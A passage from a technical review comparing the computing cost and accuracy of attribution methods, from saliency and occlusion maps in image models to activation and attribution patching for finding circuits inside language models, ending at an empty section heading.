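| Grad-CAM++ | 24.0 | 3.2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | 3.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Saliency | 31.9 | 4.3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| GradientSHAP | 32.7 | 4.4 minutes | 17 minutes |
| VarGrad | 40.4 | 5.4 minutes | 22 minutes |
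| Attention rollout (one network) | 41.0 | 0.7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| AttnLRP (one network) | 57.4 | 1.0 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 479.6 | 64 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| RISE | 669.9 | 89 minutes | 6.0 hours |
| LIME | 1,488.1 | 3.3 hours | 13.2 hours |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 | 24.5 hours | 97.9 hours |

Computing every map once takes about 31 hours, and occlusion accounts for four fifths of that. The seven fastest methods together take less than half an hour. The stability test brings the total to more than five days. The distance the occlusion patch moves at each step affects total computing time more than any other setting, since doubling it would save about 18 hours on the first set of maps alone.

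#### Why SmoothGrad looks cheaper than saliency

The order of the fast methods' running times makes little sense. SmoothGrad computes the saliency gradient for several noisy copies of the input, so it can't need less computation than saliency, yet it took a third less time. Input times gradient also took about a third less time than saliency, even though it needs one more multiplication.

Something other than arithmetic probably inflated the time for saliency. One possible cause is warm-up. The first calculations on a GPU are slow while the software allocates memory and chooses its routines, and saliency may have run first. A delay of about ten seconds per network, spread over 1,000 photographs, would explain the gap between saliency and input times gradient. Another possible cause is a timer that stops too early. A program sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish,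 so such a timer measures only the time taken to send the work, and the remaining time is counted toward the next operation that has to wait.

Nishankar and colleagues don't report how they timed the methods, or how many noisy copies, draws, steps or masks they used, so neither explanation is certain. VarGrad took almost twice as long as SmoothGrad, although both need the same kind of noisy copies, so twofold differences among these methods mean little. The gap between 20 or 40 milliseconds and 11 seconds is far too large for errors of that size to explain.

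SmoothGrad's time of 20.9 milliseconds suggests that it used few noisy copies. Myana and colleagues used 50, which they describe as the prescribed number. Fifty copies need as many passes as 50 steps of integrated gradients, so the two methods should take about equally long. If integrated gradients used 50 steps in the benchmark, SmoothGrad with 50 copies would take about half a second.

#### Whether GradientSHAP is really cheap

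GradientSHAP, the software name for expected gradients, took 32.7 milliseconds, a fifteenth of the time integrated gradients took. Since both methods compute gradients at points between a baseline and the input, the difference must come mostly from the settings. If integrated gradients used 50 steps, each step took about 9.6 milliseconds, and 32.7 milliseconds would be enough for three random draws. If it used 200 steps, the same time would be enough for about 14. Fixed overheads make these figures rough, but hundreds of draws seem very unlikely.

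So few draws leave a lot of noise. In the earlier example with two equally common baselines and a correct score of 0.5, three draws would give a typical error of 0.5, and 14 would give 0.23. In the benchmark, GradientSHAP was less stable than integrated gradients on seven of the eight networks, as would be expected if its scores were noisy, but it located the object about as well. A few draws may therefore be enough to show roughly which part of the image the model relied on, but the ranking of individual pixels would change with the seed.

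#### What the slow methods bought

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow methods bring little practical gain. Their main evidence is the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. Averaged over the eight networks, the pixel fell inside the box in about 87% of cases for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME, 84% for occlusion and 77% for integrated gradients. Occlusion took more than 500 times as long as SmoothGrad and did slightly worse.

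This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the boxes are large and usually central, so a randomly chosen pixel lands inside 61% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer a stricter measure, the share of the total score that falls within the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure, and no method scored above 0.60. Grad-CAM on one transformer, Swin-B, had a perfect score in the pointing game but scored 0.51 on the stricter measure.

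However, the researchers left occlusion, RISE and LIME out of the stricter test because they take so much computation. The claim that slow methods are no better at localisation therefore depends on the test that the researchers consider inferior. RISE, a slow method, had the best average rank of the 11 methods on the stability test. That isn't clearly an advantage, because RISE spreads its scores over the whole picture, and a nearly flat map has little that can change.

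The benchmark's main finding is that the ranking of methods on one network was a poor guide to the ranking on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks. Grad-CAM hit the box on 98% of photographs with ResNet-50 but on only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that takes less compute. A sweep over a single network would not have shown this, so a researcher who drops networks to save money loses the most informative part of the comparison.

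#### What the researchers cut

Scoring the maps also requires passes through the model. To compute a metric called faithfulness correlation, software alters a random set of pixels, here 224 of the 50,176 in the photograph, and records the change in the model's output and the sum of those pixels' scores. After several runs, it computes the correlation between the changes and the sums, which should be high if the scores describe the model well. Nishankar and colleagues reduced the number of runs per map from the usual 100 to 20 and used a single random seed to keep the computing for the whole study manageable.

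The benchmark has about 90,000 maps, so this cut saved 7.2 million forward passes, which would take ten hours at 5 milliseconds per pass. The saving is the same for saliency and occlusion maps because this metric never recomputes the attribution. The stability test does recompute it for each altered copy, which takes as much computing as the original map. Three copies are few for a test meant to find the largest change.

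Faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the 11 methods on each network and used a Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others across the networks. The p-value was 0.57, so the ranks were about what we would expect if all the methods were equally good. Localisation, stability and the concentration of the scores did separate the methods, with p-values below 0.001 even after a correction for testing five metrics. A second faithfulness metric had a corrected p-value of 0.055, just short of significance.

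The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers still differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.23 for 20 runs and 0.10 for 100. In the benchmark, the correlations for individual photographs varied by 0.22 to 0.25, which is what chance alone would produce with 20 runs. A score for a single photograph is therefore almost worthless with so few runs.

The averages over 1,000 photographs ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and some are too large to be chance if the values for different photographs are independent. Nishankar and colleagues treat the averages as noise because they are small compared with the variation between photographs, but averaging 1,000 independent values reduces the error to about 0.007. The averages don't agree across networks, however. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights pixels differently, had the highest average of the 11 methods on ResNet-50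 and the second lowest on PVT-v2. With a single seed, the errors for different photographs may also be related, which would make the averages noisier than they seem.

More runs and seeds could reveal a consistent order, but they might not. Each run changes only 0.4% of the pixels, which may hardly affect the output. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tested and leave other numbers of runs and pixels to later work.

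They also caution that the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size. Eight networks are also too few to distinguish methods with similar ranks, since the average ranks of two methods must differ by more than 5.34 places out of 11 to count as different. And a few photographs can dominate an average. In a rerun on 100 photographs with EfficientViT-B1, a single photograph raised the mean stability score of Grad-CAM++ to 276, while the median was 0.71.

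### Language models

In language models, the gap between cheap and expensive methods is similar, but every method costs more. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed eight methods on film reviews from the IMDb website, which the models had to label as positive or negative. The times below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods are new here:

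- Attention uses the attention weights of the last layer as scores.
- Value zeroing blanks out the information that one token passes to the others and measures the effect, then repeats this for each token.
- ReAGent repeatedly replaces tokens with alternatives from a smaller language model.
- Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients.

The table also gives deletion and insertion scores for the same model and reviews. Unlike the earlier curves, which followed the model's confidence, these scores measure how often the label differs from the original one, so a good attribution has a high deletion score and a low insertion score.

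| Method | Seconds per review | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.257 | 0.085 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.134 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.168 | 0.136 |
| Input times gradient | 0.63 | 0.193 | 0.129 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 0.196 | 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 | 0.169 | 0.128 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 0.182 | 0.171 |
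| Value zeroing | 45.20 | 0.262 | 0.083 |

These running times match the pass counts better than those in the image benchmark. Saliency and input times gradient take equally long, as expected. Attention needs no backward pass and takes half as long. For all 2,000 reviews in the study, input times gradient would take 21 minutes, integrated gradients 3.6 hours and value zeroing 25 hours.

Value zeroing has the best scores in both columns, but attention comes very close in less than a hundredth of the time. The ranking also depends on the task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, input times gradient beat value zeroing on both measures with the same model. Huang and Chan also propose two new metrics that compare methods while keeping the same expected amount of text. On the one that measures whether the high-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the output, input times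 gradient averaged slightly higher than value zeroing for both main models they tested.

On the film reviews, integrated gradients takes ten times as long as input times gradient and has a lower deletion score, even slightly below that of random scores. The number of steps is the likely reason to be cautious about this result. Huang and Chan used 16, in two batches of eight, as a compromise between stability and memory. In the earlier study of completeness in language models, the gap for the Llama model levelled off only at around 500 steps. At the speed in the table, 500 steps would take over three minutes per review, or more than four days for the whole set, making integrated gradients by far the slowest method. The comparison therefore shows how well the method works with a number of steps the researchers could manage, but not how well it works when its integral is accurate.

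Huang and Chan reduced ReAGent's settings because the full settings took too much computation, and its scores are close to random. Those scores may be due to a poor method or to too few passes.

The researchers who developed Grad-ELLM were timing their own method against others. The 0.32 seconds reported for it covers one attribution, run after a search for how many layers to include. They tried five settings, from one layer to 32, and used their own two metrics to pick the best for each dataset and model. The timing table leaves out both the time this search took and the advantage it gave Grad-ELLM over the other methods, which mostly ran with default settings.

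Each pass takes longer on a longer text, and methods such as value zeroing also need more passes because they treat every token separately. Longer answers can also require more computation. A film review needs an explanation for one word, "positive" or "negative", but explaining every token of a 100-token answer takes 100 attributions. For tasks with long answers, Huang and Chan limited the computation by scoring only every fifth token.

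Their scoring takes far more compute than most of the explanations. The two new metrics each use 19 levels of retained text with 15 random samples per level, so scoring one attribution takes at least 570 forward passes. Nine sets of scores, counting the random ones, for 2,000 reviews come to about ten million forward passes per model. A saliency map takes only one forward and one backward pass to compute. A sweep can easily use hundreds of times more compute to score a map than to produce it, so a fast attribution method doesn't by itself keep a study's total compute low.

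### Recorded times on different hardware

Large studies often run on whatever GPUs are free, so the recorded times depend on the machine as well as the method. Suppose a sweep uses two types of GPU, one twice as fast as the other. On the slower type, integrated gradients takes 0.48 seconds per map and occlusion takes 11 seconds, a ratio of 23. If the researchers move the occlusion jobs to the faster GPUs because those jobs delay the sweep most, the recorded time for occlusion falls to 5.5 seconds and the ratio to 11.5. If they instead run integrated gradients on the faster GPUs and occlusion on the slower ones, the ratio rises to 46.

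Averaging doesn't remove this error when the choice of machine depends on the method. It helps if the scheduler assigns jobs at random, but the times will then vary more. Sharing a GPU with another job has a similar effect but is harder to spot, because the log shows the right type of GPU.

Comparing models raises the same difficulty. Huang and Chan ran their smaller models on one RTX 6000 Ada and a 70-billion-parameter model on an A100, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. They published times only for the smaller models. That was sensible, because a ratio between the large model's time and a smaller model's would have combined the effects of model size, GPU and compression.

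Timings can also differ because of the code, even on the same hardware. Nishankar and colleagues used one library for the gradient and perturbation methods, another for Grad-CAM and its variant, and their own code for the attention methods, so a difference of a few milliseconds between Grad-CAM and saliency may come from the libraries. Pass counts avoid all these problems but miss the effect of batching, so pass counts and timings are most useful together. Good timing means discarding the first few runs and waiting for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. Reports should also give the batch size, since the time per map in a batch of 64 can be much lower than the time to produce a single map on its own.

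### Explainers trained in advance

A user who needs very many explanations can train a second network to predict them. Sarpong and Commey describe an early example by Dabkowski and Gal, whose network predicts which parts of a photograph to mask. The network gives attributions almost instantly, but the user then has to check the validity of a second model.

FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the idea to Shapley values. At each training step, the software picks an input and a random subset of its features, and runs the original model with only those features present. The explainer network predicts a score for every feature, and training adjusts it so that the scores of the present features add up to the change in output that they cause. If subsets of different sizes are weighted correctly, the best possible explainer returns the Shapley values. FastSHAP can therefore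 train without precomputed Shapley values, while other methods require the user to compute attributions the slow way first.

Training takes roughly one forward pass of the original model for each subset of each input in each round. With 10,000 photographs, 50 rounds and 16 subsets per photograph, that is 8 million passes, plus the computation needed to update the explainer. Each new explanation then takes only one forward pass of the explainer.

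Whether this pays depends on how many explanations the user needs. If training takes time $T$, the explainer takes $t_e$ per map and the method it replaces takes $t_m$, then training saves time overall when the number of maps is larger than

$$n = \frac{T}{t_m - t_e}$$

As an illustration, suppose that training takes ten hours for one network and the explainer then takes 20 milliseconds per map. Using the times from the image benchmark, the break-even points are:

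| Method replaced | Time per map | Maps needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 11.0 s | about 3,300 |
| LIME | 1.49 s | about 24,500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 s | about 78,000 |
| Saliency | 0.03 s | about 3 million |

A hospital that explains every scan for years might pass these numbers, but a sweep usually won't, because each network needs its own explainer and the benchmark had only 1,000 photographs per network. For 1,000 maps, training an explainer breaks even with occlusion only if it finishes within about three hours, and with integrated gradients only if it finishes within eight minutes. The stability test changes the result for occlusion because it raises the number of maps to 4,000 per network.

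The explainer also fixes the baseline in advance, because it learns scores only for the values that replaced absent features during training. A user who later wants to compare a patient with healthy people instead of the whole clinic has to train it again. With integrated gradients, a new baseline requires only another run on each input in question. Testing an explanation with five baselines therefore takes five runs per input with integrated gradients but five complete trainings with an explainer, or 50 hours in the example above.

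Errors can also be hard to notice. FastSHAP can shift its predicted scores to add up to the required total, so they pass the completeness check even if every score is wrong. An explainer may do well on inputs like its training data but badly on unusual ones, which are often the inputs people most want explained. Comparing the predictions with a few hundred attributions computed the slow way, from the same baseline, guards against these errors. This extra computation also counts toward $T$ and raises the break-even point.

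## Attributing to components inside language models

Attribution can also score parts of the model instead of parts of its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use these scores to find which parts of a language model matter for a task. The parts may be whole layers, attention heads (the units that move information from one token to another) or the connections between them. They may also be features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity using a large set of patterns, with only a few active at once. A circuit is a set of parts and connections that carries out a task.

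Attributing behavior to a model's components also requires a baseline, which here is another activation to compare with the component's own activation (its output). A model has so many components that the computation required often determines which method a researcher can use.

### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching measures a part's effect directly. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

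1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one part's activation with the value saved from the clean prompt.

If the third run brings back the answer "Paris", the part matters for that answer. The exchange also works in the other direction, with an activation from the corrupted prompt going into the clean run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use this second direction. If $a$ is the part's activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ is the replacement and $M$ is the output score, the effect is

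$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

The score is often a logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one.

Attribution patching estimates the same effect without rerunning the model for each part. It multiplies the activation difference by the gradient at the clean activation:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)^\top\,\nabla M(a)$$

This is integrated gradients with a single step at the clean end of the line. The sign is reversed because the formula measures the change from the clean activation to the replacement. One forward pass on each prompt gives every $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every part.

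GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The table shows how many forward passes exact patching needs for one pair of prompts, not counting the two runs that record the activations. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass in every row.

| Parts to score | Forward passes for exact patching |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 |
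| Connections from head to head | 9,504 |
| All connections | 32,491 |
| Neurons between the attention layers | 36,864 |

A head can feed every head in every later layer. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, and each pair of layers has 144 pairs of heads, which gives the 9,504 connections. The larger count also includes the token embeddings, the feed-forward layers (MLPs) and the output. It splits each head's input into three: the query and the key, which determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies from them. Doubling the number of layers doubles the heads to 288 but roughly quadruples the connections between them, to 39,744.

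Scoring each token position separately multiplies these counts by the number of positions. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

The compute comparison changes when the target is another internal component rather than the final output. One estimate in the discussion under Apollo Research's post is that scoring every connection between two layers of $d$ features takes $d^2$ forward passes with patching, but only $d$ times the number of steps in forward and backward passes with integrated gradients. With 768 features and ten steps, patching takes 589,824 forward passes and integrated gradients takes 7,680 forward and backward passes. For a single connection, patching still takes less compute because it needs only one forward pass.

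### Where one gradient fails

Saturation also makes the one-gradient estimate inaccurate. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1. Kramár and colleagues note that when only one token's key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how well the key matches the query. Suppose $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the other. The weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −8 predicts a drop of 0.020, about 1/45 of the true drop.

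Taking the gradient at $s = -2$ instead would predict 0.84, which is close. This wouldn't help if the curve were flat at both endpoints, as it is at $s = 6$ and $s = -6$.

Integrated gradients repairs the estimate by averaging the slope along the way. In the example, five midpoint steps between 6 and −2 give a drop of 0.887, within about 1% of the truth. In a whole model, however, the researcher has to decide what to move along the line, and the cost depends heavily on that. With five steps, the 12-by-12 model needs these numbers of gradients for each pair of prompts:

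| What moves from clean to replacement | Gradients |
|---|---|
| Nothing (attribution patching) | 1 |
| The input embeddings | 5 |
| The activations of one layer at a time | 60 |
| The activation of one head at a time | 720 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues (2024), interpolates between the embeddings of the two prompts. It runs the model on these blends, averages the gradient at each component, and multiplies that average by the full difference between the component's activations on the two prompts. Because the network is nonlinear, a component's activation on a half-and-half blend is generally not halfway between its activations on the two prompts. The scores therefore needn't satisfy completeness, so the usual completeness check can't show whether enough steps were used.

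Marks and colleagues moved the activations themselves when they built sparse feature circuits, which are made of autoencoder features. If several features move together, their scores sum to the effect of replacing them all at once, though one feature's score can differ from the effect of replacing it alone.

Moving one head at a time converges to that head's exact effect, but it makes little sense as a way to save computing, because exact patching gets the same number with one forward pass per head, or 144 passes in total.

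Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem with less compute in AtP\*, their revised version of attribution patching. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. In the example, the method would use the true drop of 0.878 in the weight. Correcting every query and key this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation, which can occur when a head's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the true total is 0.2. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by a quarter gives a total of 0, and the head drops out of the ranking. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This prevents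 many cancellations but adds 12 backward passes in a 12-layer model.

### How the estimates compare with exact patching

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the one-gradient estimate to connections, a method called edge attribution patching. Automated circuit discovery removes connections one at a time by exact patching. Five months later, Kramár and colleagues compared several fast substitutes for exact patching by how many forward passes each needed to find the most important parts. Attribution patching clearly beat the other substitutes, and AtP\* improved on it. In Pythia-12B, most of the parts that plain attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, as expected from saturation.

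Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four tasks and four models. One task is indirect object identification (IOI), which asks the model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The benchmark keeps the circuit's activations, replaces everything else with activations from a contrasting prompt, and computes

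$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. If it is 3 for the full model, −3 with nothing kept and 2.4 for the circuit, then $f = 0.9$. The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes and measures the area between $f$ and 1, so 0 is the best score.

The table shows the IOI results. Its last column comes from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. That column gives the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher values are better there.

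| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving the embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole heads and layers | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

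Integrated gradients helps a lot for connections in Qwen but hardly at all in GPT-2, where one gradient was already good enough. Averaged over all the tasks, the version that moves the embeddings did best, and it also takes less compute. Whole heads and layers score poorly partly because the benchmark's size measure counts keeping one head as keeping all of its outgoing connections.

Exact patching came first on GPT-2 but, surprisingly, did far worse than its approximation on Qwen and worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was so slow. They also note that it measures each connection alone, while a circuit test replaces thousands at once. Measuring every part's effect accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

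If two tokens carry the same information, removing the attention to one shifts weight to the other, and the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and proves that it makes gradients vanish even for influential attention scores. The paper's method, GIM, adjusts the gradient to approximate changing several attention scores at once, and the paper reports the best results on the benchmark's circuit track. But when Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used GIM to estimate the effects of single heads, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. GIM therefore seems to be good for assembling circuits but poor for predicting the effect of patching one head.

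Zhang and Wang measured how far several methods were from exact patching on the five parts with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. On IOI, the error of attribution patching was 18.1% for GPT-2 and 19.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ten steps of integrated gradients, moving one head at a time, cut the GPT-2 error to 3.3%. For models of 8 billion parameters or more they judged this infeasible, at about 25 GPU-days per task. Their own correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

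$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = (a'-a)^\top\nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^\top H\,(a'-a)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Split into five steps, it reached 3.0% on GPT-2 and 3.5% on Llama. In one setting with very large activation differences, Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, from 22% to 47%.

Even the single-step version of the correction needs two backward passes per head, while exact patching needs one forward pass per head. The explanation of the error is more useful than the correction. The curvature that causes it comes mostly from the rest of the network and has almost no correlation with the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, so a fix based only on the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse.

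On factual recall, none of the methods closely approximated the exact effects. For the three smaller models, integrated gradients had errors of 32% to 64%, and the five-step correction's error was within half a percentage point of that each time. By completeness, moving one head along the line should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps increases. Since two different approximations agree on such a large error, the cause is more likely a mismatch between what the exact and approximate calculations measured, such as a difference in numerical precision or in the positions patched, than too few steps.

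### The replacement activation is a baseline

All these comparisons take the replacement activation as given. Suppose that two heads simply add to the model's score for the name "Mary". Head A detects that the next word should be a name, and head B carries which name it should be. On the clean prompt, A adds 3 and B adds 2. On a contrasting prompt with the names swapped, A still adds 3 but B adds −2. Patching then gives these drops in the score:

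| Replacement | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 |
| Average over general text (A: 0.5, B: 0) | 2.5 | 2 |
| Average over prompts of this task (A: 3, B: 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Contrasting prompt | 0 | 4 |

Every number is exact, but each measures the effect of a different replacement. Using zero measures what happens if the head writes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that this removes both the head's average output and its variation between inputs, whereas using a mean removes only the variation. With the general-text average, A therefore still gets credit for detecting that a name is due, while with the task average it gets credit only for what distinguishes one prompt of the task from another.

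A matched contrasting prompt narrows the question most, to what makes the model answer "Mary" rather than "John". Mueller and colleagues note that the contrast largely defines the task. Replacing the original name with a random one changes the question to why the model prefers the right name to a random one.

Resampling replaces a head's activation with its activation on another input, often chosen at random. This measures how much the output depends on the information the head carries about this particular prompt. The replacement is an activation the model actually produces, but a single draw is noisy for the same reasons as a single baseline drawn from the training data.

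Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation, which replaces a component with a constant trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. The remaining drop in performance measures how much the model must lose without the component's information. The method requires extra training, and Mueller and colleagues used a simplified version because the full one took too much computing.

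#### Does the choice change the results?

Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts in two ways, either by adding strong random noise to the key words' embeddings or by swapping those words for similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which an earlier study had taken as evidence of where the model recalls facts. The peak was much weaker with swapped words, and across settings it was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping.

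Zhang and Nanda also looked for the attention heads of a known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small, using 500 prompts. With the probability of the right name as the score, swapping words detected one of the three "name mover" heads and neither of the two heads that detect repeated names. Adding noise detected no name movers and one of the repeated-name heads, and it gave one helpful head a negative effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words because noise may push the model into states that it never reaches on real text. Swapping is a good default. It gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks, so neither method always finds less.

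Scores for whole circuits can change even more with the baseline. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) traced the components behind single predictions in a small model with GPT-2's architecture. Replacing these components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Keeping only these components and replacing the rest of the model with zeros preserved the prediction in 33% of cases, compared with only 5% for means and 3% for resampled values.

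Oskin's explanation is that most of what the model's components output lowers the predicted token's score. Replacing those outputs with zeros removes this effect, so even a weak circuit can produce the prediction. His main claim, that eight components are enough to produce a prediction, also relies on zeros, although there he replaced only the components at one token position. That experiment would be worth repeating with mean values.

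Results can also depend on which prompts a mean is taken over. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up labels from examples in a prompt, first averaged over all its pairs of labels and later only over prompts of the same kind. It matched its resampled prompts in the same way. The matched values reversed one result. For a Qwen model with symbols as labels, the circuit's preference for the right answer went from +0.49 to −0.28, so the circuit alone now favoured the wrong label. This is a real-model example of the difference between the two averages in the table above.

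The benchmark results are more mixed. Edge attribution patching on GPT-2 scored 0.03 with contrasting prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimized constants, where lower is better. But the benchmark also used contrasting prompts to score the circuits, which favoured that choice, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. On the model with a known circuit, where the score doesn't depend on any replacement and higher is better, contrasting prompts came last, with 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimized constants. One small model isn't enough to show which replacement is best, but contrasting prompts have less of a lead than the main results suggest.

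Published circuits are hard to compare for the same reason. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in any test of a circuit: the size of the parts, whether to replace parts or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, which prompt's activations to overwrite, and whether to replace the circuit or everything else. No two of the published studies it tabulates make the same six choices.

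Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to do without a contrasting prompt. They compute gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt, find the directions that the gradients share, and score each part by its share in those directions. On twelve tasks in two small models, the method did as well as or better than edge attribution patching and its variants. It searches for a circuit without a baseline, but the test still used one, since it replaced the top-scoring parts with activations from corrupted prompts.

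### Screening first, then patching

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual practice for connections, which is to rank them with a cheap estimate and confirm the leading ones by intervention. The full procedure, much of it from Kramár and colleagues, goes as follows:

1. Choose the contrasting prompt or other replacement, and use it for both the estimate and the exact patching.
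2. Run attribution patching on every part, with the correction for queries and keys if they are among the parts.
3. Average the sizes of the estimates over many prompt pairs. Averaging signed values would let positive and negative effects cancel.
4. Patch the parts exactly, starting from the largest estimate, and continue well past the number of parts expected in the circuit.
5. Patch random groups of the remaining parts, to see whether the ranking missed anything large.

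For the fifth step, suppose each group contains a random half of the remaining parts. The chance that ten groups all leave out a particular missed part is then about 1 in 1,000. If that part has a large effect, the effect should show up in at least one group, unless other parts in the group cancel it.

Screening the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small isn't worth the trouble, since patching all of them takes only 146 forward passes. Screening the 32,491 connections and then patching the top 200 takes about 200 passes, roughly 160 times fewer than patching every connection.

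A researcher who needs accurate values for all the components, not just the most important ones, can measure some exactly and use those measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 neurons per layer of Gemma-2-9B. They chose some of these as a representative sample and shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same running time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. Both approaches were nearly perfect at finding the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little to an ordinary search.

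The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Reusing errors from earlier prompts was also risky. It cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall but raised it by 52% for one model on IOI.

Attribution patching can leave important parts off the list of candidates for exact patching, because saturation and cancellation can make their estimates tiny, as in the examples above. In GPT-2 on IOI, Zhang and Wang found a head that exact patching ranked 7th and attribution patching ranked 27th, because the estimate was 4.4 times too small. The list would have to include at least the top 27 estimates to catch this head.

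Exact patching can also miss a part because of the choice of replacement. If the part's activation is the same on both prompts, as head A's is when the names are swapped, patching changes nothing and the measured effect is zero. A black baseline misses a black pixel for the same reason. Only a different replacement can reveal the part's effect.

Backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail, are harder to find because removing one while the main heads still work changes very little. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well removing one head at a time ranks the known backup heads of GPT-2 Small above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.60 when the head's output was replaced with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. The paper's own method, which scores heads while others are removed, reached 0.94 to 0.97 whatever the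 replacement. After confirming the leading heads, a researcher should therefore replace them all together and search the rest again.

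## Scoring methods when the score has a baseline of its own

The circuit benchmark in the previous section used activations from contrasting prompts both to find circuits and to score them, which favoured methods that made the same choice. Benchmarks for input attributions have a similar problem. Most of them remove the features that an attribution ranks highest and measure how the output changes. A model can't run with missing inputs, so the software replaces each removed feature with a fill value. This value is a second baseline, and benchmark designers usually pick it without regard to the baselines of the methods they compare.

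### How removal tests work

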